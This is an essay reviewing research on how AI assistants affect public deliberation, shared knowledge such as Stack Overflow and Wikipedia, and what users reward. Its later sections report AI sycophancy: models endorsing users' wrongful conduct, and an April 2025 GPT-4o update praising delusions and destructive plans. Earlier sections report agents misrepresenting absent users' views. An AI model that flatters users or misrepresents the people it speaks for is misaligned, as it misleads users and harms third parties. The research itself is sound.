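The strongest evidence that assistants damage deliberation concerns what people infer about one another from their writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults each to rate their agreement with a political proposal, list their reasons and write a paragraph giving their view. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

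Another 10,017 people, who didn't know that AI might be involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 measures. The main comparison left out the 16% of AI versions that writers liked less than their own, since people would be unlikely to send those. The table compares some of the changes in readers' ratings with how acceptable writers said each kind of change would be. Higher acceptance scores mean writers minded less.

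| What readers judged | Change with AI, on a 100-point scale | Writers' average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| How informative the paragraph was | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| How clear it was | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| How relevant it was | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| How extreme the writer's view was | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also seemed more confident and optimistic, and less angry. The odds that readers would put a writer in a higher education category were about five times as high with AI.

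The assisted paragraphs gave readers more uniform impressions of the writers on 22 of the 29 measures. Writers who seemed unsure in their own paragraphs seemed 18.3 points more confident in the assisted versions, while those who already seemed very confident gained only 2.6 points. An official reading the assisted versions would find it harder to tell unsure citizens from confident ones.

Study design may explain why Röttger and colleagues found a rise in apparent extremity while Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users wrote more neutral essays. The heavy users could turn to the assistant before they had settled on a view. Röttger and colleagues had people state a view first and then gave it to the model, which may have made the model argue for it more forcefully.

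Writers said they disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases and edited it in only 23%. Röttger and colleagues tested whether this was only because writers were unaware of the distortions by warning another group about them. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI version or preferred it to their own.

The researchers then tried to reduce the exaggeration. Telling a model to preserve the writer's position didn't help, but generating several drafts and using software to pick the one whose apparent position was closest to the writer's own cut the exaggeration by 55%. However, the share of writers who preferred the AI version to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the chosen drafts also made them seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers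 will have little incentive to offer less distorting assistants unless someone finds a way around this trade-off.

That directly supports the pessimists' claim that selecting for user approval can preserve a socially harmful feature. It isn't conclusive, because the writers compared the corrected text with their own writing, whereas a customer choosing between products would compare it with another assistant's text. Nearly half of the writers still preferred the corrected version to their own.

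Two further experiments measured effects on readers. In one, people chose how much of 20p to send a paragraph's author, knowing that the author would receive triple the amount and could return some. They sent 1.56p more to authors who had used AI. In the other, assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than unassisted ones did. Both effects were larger for paragraphs that AI had distorted more. However, AI also distorted weak writing more than strong writing, so some of the difference may come from readers responding to better writing.

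The writers had little at stake and might have edited a letter to their own council more carefully. The models also date from 2025. But all three distorted readers' impressions in much the same way, so switching between them would have made little difference.

### Why the writer of a letter doesn't notice

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that officials learn less from fluent comments once nearly everyone uses an assistant. To illustrate this with invented figures, suppose 10,000 residents write to the council in the bypass consultation. Half care strongly about the bypass and half only mildly, and officials take a detailed letter as a sign of strong concern.

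| | Before assistants | When most people use one |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly concerned residents who send a detailed letter | 4,000 of 5,000 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Mildly concerned residents who send a detailed letter | 1,000 of 5,000 | 4,000 of 5,000 |
| Chance that a detailed letter comes from someone strongly concerned | 80% | 53% |
| Chance that a plain letter comes from someone strongly concerned | 20% | 33% |

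Half of the residents care strongly, so an official who guessed without opening a letter would be right 50% of the time. A detailed letter used to raise that accuracy to 80%, but it raises it only to 53% once most people use an assistant.

No individual could notice their own contribution to this. When an assistant helps one mildly concerned resident write a detailed letter, the 80% falls to 79.98%. The resident sees a clear letter that makes their points well and has no reason to think anything went wrong.

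Giving up the assistant would also backfire. A strongly concerned resident who went back to writing a plain letter would look less concerned than neighbours who kept using an assistant (33% against 53%), and officials would learn almost nothing more from the other letters.

The loss comes with a benefit. Another 500 residents who care strongly can now send a detailed letter, and some of them may have struggled to write one before. Detailed letters always favoured people who write easily, but if officials start to rely on attendance at evening meetings instead, they will favour people who are free in the evenings.

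Officials see all the letters, so they are more likely than residents to notice the change. But they can't easily tell which letters were written with an assistant's help, and they aren't the assistant's customers. Summaries can also hide a loss. An official who gets a clear one-page summary of the letters sees no reason to complain, and a resident may never find out that it left out their unusual point.

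### Agents that speak for absent users

People could also leave their part in public deliberation entirely to AI. Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join debates on its own, write opinions in the user's name and rank proposals for a joint statement.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared opinions that agents wrote unprompted from their notes with opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. The average similarity score between opinions in the same debate was 0.745 for unprompted opinions and 0.649 for those that followed an interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

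This suggests that the models partly substituted their own standard views for their users'. The comparison is weak, though, because it sets 766 unprompted opinions against only 33 from interviews, without random assignment of users. People who complete an interview may already hold more unusual opinions, and the interviews may have covered topics on which answers naturally vary more.

Users could correct anything their agent had written, and a weekly email pointed them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents the site hosted had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been happy with what their agents wrote, but many probably never checked, so they had nothing to complain about. Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort a group's decision while making participation look broad, and that the people affected might not see the damage.

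### AI that helps groups agree

The site is named partly after a more encouraging project, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which is itself named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The Habermas Machine mediates between people who disagree. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A ranked-choice count of the predicted votes selects the best ones. The members criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set of statements.

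In the original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), 5,734 participants rated an AI mediator's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. They preferred the AI's statements in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups disagreed less after AI-mediated discussion, but not after discussion without a mediator.

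Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the AI mediator's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many members held them. After members criticized these statements, the revised versions gave the minority more than its proportional share, so the mediator did not produce agreement by ignoring the minority. The main findings also held in a demographically representative British sample. The AI wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators took minutes, so it could make deliberation practical for many more people.

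Unlike an ordinary assistant, which tries to please a single user, the Habermas Machine looks for a statement that a whole group will accept. But nobody can use it alone, so a council or some other organizer has to bring people together. The results show that AI can improve deliberation when someone sets it up for that purpose, but they provide little evidence about what happens when citizens each consult their own assistant.

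Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. It also discusses Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who think such technology can take the politics out of public decisions and bypass the organizations that normally represent people. In the experiments, participants sent their opinions and criticisms to the mediator instead of arguing with each other. They may have found common ground without getting any better at dealing with people who disagree, the skill Hartzog and Silbey fear people will lose.

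A statement people agree on can also be too vague to use. Low and colleagues tried ten ways of producing a joint statement on Habermolt and had two language models judge the results. The method that best represented the agents' views scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on the statement. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements represented those views less well overall. People can object to specifics such as a deadline or who must pay.

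### Trust in institutions

Hartzog and Silbey predict that institutions will lose legitimacy as AI spreads, but they cite no study that measures a change in public trust. Their most direct example is Northeastern University, where they say AI-generated teaching made students lose faith in their teachers. That case and the surveys they cite about colleagues and classrooms are weak evidence that AI reduces trust in courts, science, the news or government.

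The evidence on trust between individuals is mixed. Workers who received poor AI output trusted the sender less. In Röttger and colleagues' study, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, but didn't know about the AI. The results may differ because AI raises trust until people detect it. If readers came to suspect all polished writing, honest people who write well would be trusted less too. Trust in some institutions could also rise if Williams is right that assistants draw people towards expert opinion.

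Any effect of assistants would add to a much older decline in public trust and community life. Horwitz notes that polls have shown public trust in institutions falling year after year, and Putnam dated the decline in American community life to the 1960s. Horwitz also cites a staff revolt at the *New York Times* in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, as a sign that people inside institutions were already losing respect for their rules and roles. Horwitz thinks AI may be speeding up this decline.

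A fall in trust since 2022 would therefore not show that assistants caused it. Researchers would have to find that trust fell faster than expected from earlier trends, and rule out other causes such as political scandals. They could also randomly choose which participants in a study get an assistant, then ask all of them about their trust in institutions a year later.

Even that experiment could miss most of a harm that also affects people who don't use assistants. If assisted letters lead a council to ignore letters, residents without an assistant lose influence too, and may lose just as much trust. The two groups would then give similar answers, and the experiment would seem to show no effect. To detect the harm, researchers would need to compare whole towns where people or officials started using assistants at different times.

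## Whether private reliance on assistants runs down shared knowledge

A programmer who gets a solution from an assistant in private may never post it where others can find it. If enough people solved their problems this way, the result could be knowledge collapse, a lasting loss of shared knowledge or of its variety.

Economists have shown how private reliance on assistants could run down shared knowledge, though only under strong assumptions. People now contribute far less to at least one important public resource than they did before ChatGPT, but it is much less clear that society knows less as a result.

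### Learning as a by-product

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work or how a disease develops, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge is about one person's situation, such as how much risk an investor can bear or what symptoms a patient has. In the model, context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who sees the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it.

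Let *X* be the community's stock of general knowledge and *Y* a person's knowledge of their own situation. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if the person gets both right:

payoff = *G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − *e*<sup>α</sup>/α

*G*(*X*) is the chance of being right about the general facts, and *G*(*Y*) is the chance of being right about one's own situation. (Formally, *G*(*X*) is the chance that a normally distributed error with variance 1/*X* is smaller than 1.) The last term is the cost of the person's effort to learn, *e*. Leaving out a constant, their knowledge of their own situation is

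*Y* = *y*<sub>0</sub> + *e* + τ,

where *y*<sub>0</sub> is what they knew already and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. The community's general knowledge in the next period is

next *X* = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(*X* + *kE*)).

Here *E* is everyone's average effort, *k* is how well the community pools what people learn, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. If nobody makes an effort, *X* shrinks every period because old knowledge goes out of date.

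The collective-action problem arises because each person chooses *e*, but the common stock depends on *E*, which one person in a large community can't noticeably change. People therefore study only as much as is worthwhile for their own decisions and ignore what their learning gives to others. Accurate advice makes this worse. When the AI already gets someone's situation nearly right, extra study adds little to *Y*, so they study less and add less general knowledge to the common stock. A smaller stock makes study even less worthwhile, because knowing your own situation is less useful when you don't understand the general facts.

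People in the model live for one period, and what they learn becomes part of shared knowledge afterwards, so even if everyone alive agreed to study harder, only their successors would benefit.

### Better advice and worse decisions

The table gives results from these equations when α is 2, *y*<sub>0</sub> is 1, *k* is 10 and Σ² is 0.25. "At first" means before the stock of general knowledge has changed.

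| Accuracy of AI advice (τ) | Right about their own situation in the long run | Right about the general facts in the long run | Decisions that succeed at first | Decisions that succeed in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 72% | 83% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 85% | 76% | 71% | 65% |
| 3 | 95% | 61% | 79% | 58% |
| 8 | Over 99% | 28% | 83% | 28% |

The most accurate advice gives the best results at first but the worst in the long run. Once advice is nearly perfect, improving it adds very little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage than the last. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild technical condition, that long-run welfare falls once accuracy passes a certain point, and they consider whether regulators should limit accuracy.

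The model has no competing companies. If companies did compete for users, they would push accuracy past the level that is best in the long run, because each user does best with the most accurate assistant available, given the current stock of shared knowledge.

### The conditions for total collapse

General knowledge never disappears completely in this example. Whether it can disappear depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. In the model, a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about ε%, where ε = 1/(α − 1).

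When the stock of general knowledge, *X*, is very small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to *X*², but people choose effort proportional to *X*<sup>ε/2</sup>. If ε is greater than 4, the effort people choose falls faster than the effort needed as the stock shrinks, so a community that has lost most of its general knowledge loses the rest. If ε is less than 4, even a tiny stock grows back to some positive level, although more accurate advice lowers that level.

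When ε is greater than 4, the outcome also depends on the AI's accuracy. Below a critical level of accuracy, communities that start with general knowledge above a tipping point keep it, and the others lose it all. Above the critical level, every community loses all its general knowledge. Better pooling of knowledge raises the critical level, but only slowly.

Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate ε from data. If ε were above 4, halving the reward for learning would cut effort by about 94% or more, which is a very strong response. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) says that where people can't cut back on learning as easily, as in professions with mandatory training, AI would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it. Gradual erosion requires much weaker assumptions than total collapse, so it is the more plausible danger.

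### When AI learns from its own output

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes another way private use could damage something shared. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety that can occur when developers train a model on the output of earlier ones.

In their model, people work in pairs and split the value of what they produce. Each person can do their share of the work, have AI do it, or do nothing. Working costs *c*<sub>h</sub>, and using AI costs a smaller amount, *c*<sub>a</sub>. A pair produces *b* if both people do the work themselves and *a* if both use AI, with

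*a* = *b* − *mx*,

where *x* is the share of the population using AI and *m* is the strength of model collapse.

In one of the paper's examples, *b* is 4.5, *c*<sub>h</sub> is 2, *c*<sub>a</sub> is 1.5 and *m* is 2. Without AI, everyone earns 2.5. The first person to use AI earns 3, because it takes less effort than unaided work and is still just as good. Others follow and the AI gets worse, until half the population uses it and everyone earns 2.25. No one person would gain by going back to unaided work, but everyone is worse off than before AI arrived.

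People who still do their own work put in as much effort and contribute as much as before, but they benefit less because many of their partners now contribute less. AI users end up no better off than they do, so both groups have lost. Baumann and colleagues prove that this happens whenever people would have done a task themselves if AI were unavailable and the population settles into a mixture of human and AI work. They expect the problem in fiction, journalism and scientific research, where published AI output can end up in training data.

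AI does better in other cases. If *m* is only 0.4, everyone uses AI and earns 2.6. AI also helps with tasks that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing routine meetings. But people who get used to AI for meetings may start using it for journalism too, and in the paper's two-task model this habit can turn an overall gain into a loss.

The two models make nearly opposite assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the AI stays accurate while human knowledge fades, which harms later generations. Baumann and colleagues assume that human ability stays the same while the AI gets worse, which harms its current users. Markets have a better chance of limiting this second kind of damage, because users can notice that an assistant is getting worse. A developer could win them back by filtering AI-written text out of its training data, though Baumann and colleagues' model doesn't include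 developers.

It also assumes that AI work is never better than human work, which is already false for some tasks. And AI models have become much more capable as their use has spread, so if model collapse has done any damage, improvements have outweighed it.

How developers build these systems may also matter. In a related model, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that a system that updates too quickly on people's beliefs can't reliably improve their learning across a wide range of settings, while systems trained on local or topic-specific data can.

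### Experts, enthusiasts and AI that makes discoveries

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in Acemoglu and colleagues' model has the same motive and nobody produces general knowledge on purpose. Robbins draws on anthropological research on grandmothers, who in every human population studied keep working after their childbearing years and help younger relatives survive. Senior doctors, engineers and teachers can similarly maintain knowledge because of their professional role, their reputation or their concern for the people who depend on them, and AI advice doesn't remove those reasons. neosimbionte, in *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, makes the broader point that people don't learn only because it is efficient.

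As Robbins points out, such people would add a steady flow of general knowledge to the model, so the stock could never fall to zero. In the last row of the table, very accurate advice eventually reduces success to 28%. A steady flow equal to a tenth of what people contributed before AI would raise that to 62%, slightly better than having no AI.

But the flow might not stay steady if newcomers stop learning from experienced staff, as Hartzog and Silbey fear. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by the economist Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level tasks has this effect.

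AI can also add to shared knowledge. It now proves important new theorems in mathematics, where software can check each proof. In an extension of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a steady flow of discoveries from AI rules out total collapse and raises the stock of general knowledge, although for any given flow, more accurate personal advice still lowers that stock. Progress in AI could increase both the flow and the accuracy, and the outcome would depend on which effect was larger. In the example with very accurate advice, AI discoveries equal to half of what people used to contribute would raise success to 77%.

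The outlook may therefore differ by subject. Knowledge in mathematics could grow even if most people studied it less, as long as someone publishes the results. It is harder for AI to add reliable knowledge about local politics or how patients feel after an operation, because software can't check claims about these subjects as easily and the facts often have to come from people.

AI can also help by gathering and sharing what people already know. In another extension, Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge still declines unless this pooling improves fast enough as AI advice becomes more accurate. Pooling would also help less if it left out unusual claims, and chatbots' answers tend to cover a narrower range of claims than web searches do.

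Ryu reports the criticism that AI more often complements learning than replaces it, with the protein-structure system AlphaFold as an example. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer thinks the model is too optimistic, because markets already pay well for private predictions and too little for checking claims and building common knowledge.

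### Questions people no longer ask in public

The clearest evidence of falling contributions comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It also cites Burtch and colleagues, who found that the decline was mainly among newer users.

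The decline has since become much larger. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 2.3 million questions on 30 programming languages. By November 2025, people were asking about 80% fewer questions than expected from the trend before ChatGPT.

The pattern of the decline suggests that assistants caused much of it. Questions fell most for widely used programming languages, for which models had the most training text. In a sample of questions about Python, the share of basic questions fell from about 33% to 7%, and the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Han and colleagues also cite research that found no comparable decline on Reddit, where people go more for conversation. However, their data begin in November 2020, during the pandemic, so the earlier trend may be a poor guide to what would have happened without ChatGPT.

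Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed groups of Stack Overflow users for a year before and a year after ChatGPT's release. After the release, people who had mainly asked questions asked fewer and answered more. Their answers became more similar to GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. People who had mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share of them.

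### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has lost readers, but the cause is less clear. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center. The foundation blamed both generative AI and social media, Gizmodo reports. An article in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia editors, cites an outside estimate that visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. Its writer thinks the main cause is that younger people prefer scrolling through short fragments to reading articles, and that AI has only sped this up.

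In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results in the United States, months before it did so in the European Union. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates this part of AI's effect by comparing search-engine visits to English Wikipedia articles with those to the same articles in German and French. The summaries reduced visits to the English articles by about 5%, or roughly 100 million a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on readers who saw the summaries was probably larger.

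Wikipedia needs readers partly because some of them become editors or donors, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation fears losing both. So far there is little evidence that AI has reduced editing. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compares articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate well with articles it couldn't, over the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. Views of the articles it could imitate fell relative to the others. Among newer articles, edits seemed to follow the same pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level and arose mainly because people edited the other articles more. The study therefore doesn't show that people are writing less on Wikipedia, though Acemoglu and colleagues cite it as a sign that they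 are.

Wikipedia's volunteer work was also shrinking long before assistants existed. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) found that edits to English Wikipedia peaked around 2007 and that article edits have since fallen by about 55%. After ChatGPT's release, work on the site's rules and policies dropped by more than 20% relative to article edits, with no lasting change in the trend. Because they used article edits as the baseline, they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT affected article editing itself.

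### Fewer contributions or less knowledge

Contributions can fall without any loss of shared knowledge. A beginner who asks how to write a loop in Python is probably repeating a question that many people have already answered, so the public loses almost nothing if the beginner asks an assistant instead.

The loss of harder questions matters more. Their number has probably fallen, even though their share has risen. Suppose the old trend predicted 100 questions, 15 of them advanced. If people now ask only 20 questions and 54% are advanced, there are about 11 advanced questions, while basic questions fall from 33 to one or two. This calculation is rough because it applies the shares for Python to the decline across all 30 languages, but it suggests that most, but not all, of the missing questions were easy.

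Knowledge on the site could also decline while contributions rise, if people post answers that they copied from an assistant and haven't tested. Kim and colleagues found that former askers wrote more answers but had fewer of them accepted, which may be a sign of this.

Old answers remain available, so any loss of shared knowledge would appear slowly, as software changed and the answers went out of date. It would be easiest to see in new problems. Researchers could measure how long a reliable public solution takes to appear after a new version of a programming language introduces a fault, or whether mistakes in Wikipedia articles now last longer. The studies of Stack Overflow and Wikipedia instead measure visits, posts and edits, which are easier to count.

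Individual programmers have little reason to complain about the decline, since most of those who left presumably get faster answers from an assistant. AI companies have a stronger reason to care, because they need new human writing to train their models. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI made an agreement with Stack Overflow in 2024 to use the site's content. Such deals may help keep a site running, but they don't by themselves give programmers a reason to post the solutions they find with an assistant.

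## What users reward and what they punish

The programmers who stopped posting on Stack Overflow presumably had no complaint about their assistants. Pessimists about markets think this is typical, because they assume users don't punish features that harm society. Flattery is a good test of that assumption because it can harm both users and the people around them, and researchers have measured how users respond to it.

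Users punish faults they can see, sometimes within days. They often reward flattery, though they may turn against an assistant's advice after acting on it and regretting it. There is very little evidence that they reward or punish an assistant for its effects on society.

### Flattery in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 11,587 prompts to test how often 11 language models endorse what their users have done or plan to do. Some prompts asked for everyday advice, and others described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Of the total, 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose readers had voted that the writer was at fault.

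On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, since a ratio would be undefined for the Reddit posts, where the human endorsement rate is zero by design. The models sided with the writers of those posts 51% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model. The flattering version of this model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

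| Effect of flattery, compared with criticism | Imagined quarrels | Participants' own quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | 21–28% lower | 10% lower |

People nevertheless rated the quality of the flattering answers 9–15% higher. They also trusted the flattering model more, and after discussing their own quarrels they were 13% more willing to use it again. Many didn't recognize the flattery and described the model as "objective" or "fair".

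Part of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who isn't the customer. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Someone who never gets an apology is unlikely to find out that an assistant was involved. This harm is an externality, but most of it falls on one or two identifiable people. The user may also lose a friend who feels wronged.

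The experiments have important limits. They measured what people intended to do after a single conversation. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. Cheng and colleagues also left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral answers as approval. Participants preferred flattery to disapproval, but they might have liked tactful, honest advice just as much.

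This may explain why Conlon and Schwardmann's participants disliked an extra-sycophantic assistant. The ordinary assistant probably flattered them a little already. Users may like an assistant that agrees with them more than a friend would, but dislike one that flatters them too much. If so, competition would remove extreme flattery and leave a milder kind that still makes users less likely to apologize to other people.

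### When users regret the advice later

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm to users in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. By their definition, an assistant disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgements away from what they really value, or leads them to act against their values. In one example, similar to the letters about the bypass, someone who wants to protect a forest from development has an AI draft a public comment that doesn't reflect their position.

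The researchers usually couldn't see what users valued or what they did next, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

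| What the conversation could distort | What a severe case looks like | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

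Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average, whether the risk was to users' beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and regretted it almost immediately. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

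The low ratings are partly a result of the method. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, so these users were likely to be dissatisfied. The sample also includes only people who chose to leave a rating, and someone who regrets a message a week later may never go back to the conversation to rate it.

A user who only later regrets relying on an assistant still has a reason to punish it. Someone who loses a friend over a message that an assistant wrote may stop asking for such help, switch to another assistant or warn other people.

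A purely societal harm never gives users a reason to punish the assistant. For example, when letters to the council are polished, the council can tell less about who cares strongly. If a company asked users a month after a conversation whether it had helped them, it would hear about many messages they regretted and could train its model to avoid them, but it would learn nothing about the harm done by the letters.

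Training assistants on favourable ratings doesn't necessarily make them more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer and is used to train assistants. They had it score up to 32 possible answers to each of 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies. Selecting the answers it scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. Training with this model might not make the problem worse, but it wouldn't reliably correct it.

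### The flattering update of April 2025

Users can also punish flattery quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, four days after starting to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's mistakes in detail.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

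Before the release, the model did well in most of OpenAI's tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

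By then there were widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and thanked the people who had spoken up.

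The same update did well with test users but badly in public. One possible reason is that a rating records whether one person liked one answer, while people who compare answers online can see that ChatGPT is praising everyone, so the praise loses its appeal. Comparing answers could also expose other patterns, such as an assistant giving thousands of residents the same three arguments about a bypass.

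After the backlash, OpenAI removed only the additional flattery by going back to the previous version of GPT-4o. It says its staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

### The protest of August 2025

Less than four months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested, and OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

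*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts from 381 accounts, published between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or companion, and about 13% described depending on it, mainly for work. Many users also objected to having no say. They talked about rights in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9% of other posts.

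Relatively few of these users talked about switching to another company's assistant. Lai suggests they saw GPT-4o as a particular companion that existed only on OpenAI's service, so leaving would not have brought it back.

This time, much of the pressure was for a warmer assistant. OpenAI had described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at reducing unhealthy emotional reliance (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). In October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version of ChatGPT that could have a personality more like the one people had liked in GPT-4o (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from these users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

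The protesters weren't necessarily demanding flattery. A friendly tone is different from agreement, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments a warmer tone didn't change how people judged their own behaviour. Some users had practical complaints about GPT-5. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) quotes one who had used GPT-4o to critique fiction and complained that GPT-5 made things up and pretended to have read their story.

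The protesters only delayed GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and says only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day by then. That figure probably understates how many people wanted it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying users.

| | April 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI changed | It released a more flattering version of GPT-4o | It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 |
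| What users objected to | Obviously excessive praise and agreement | Losing a model they liked or relied on, without a choice |
| Which way users pushed | Away from flattery | Towards a warmer personality and more choice |
| What OpenAI did next | It restored the previous version within about five days | It restored GPT-4o to paying users within a day, then retired it six months later |

In both cases, users experienced a sudden change, knew which company had made it, and could ask for a simple remedy, the return of the old version. Diffuse harms are much harder to protest against. If public debate gets duller over ten years, users can't blame a particular release or fix the problem by restoring an earlier one.

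Some critics in April objected on behalf of others, especially people whose delusions ChatGPT might encourage. So users sometimes punish a provider for harm to strangers, though in this case the victims were easy to picture.

### Why people switch assistants

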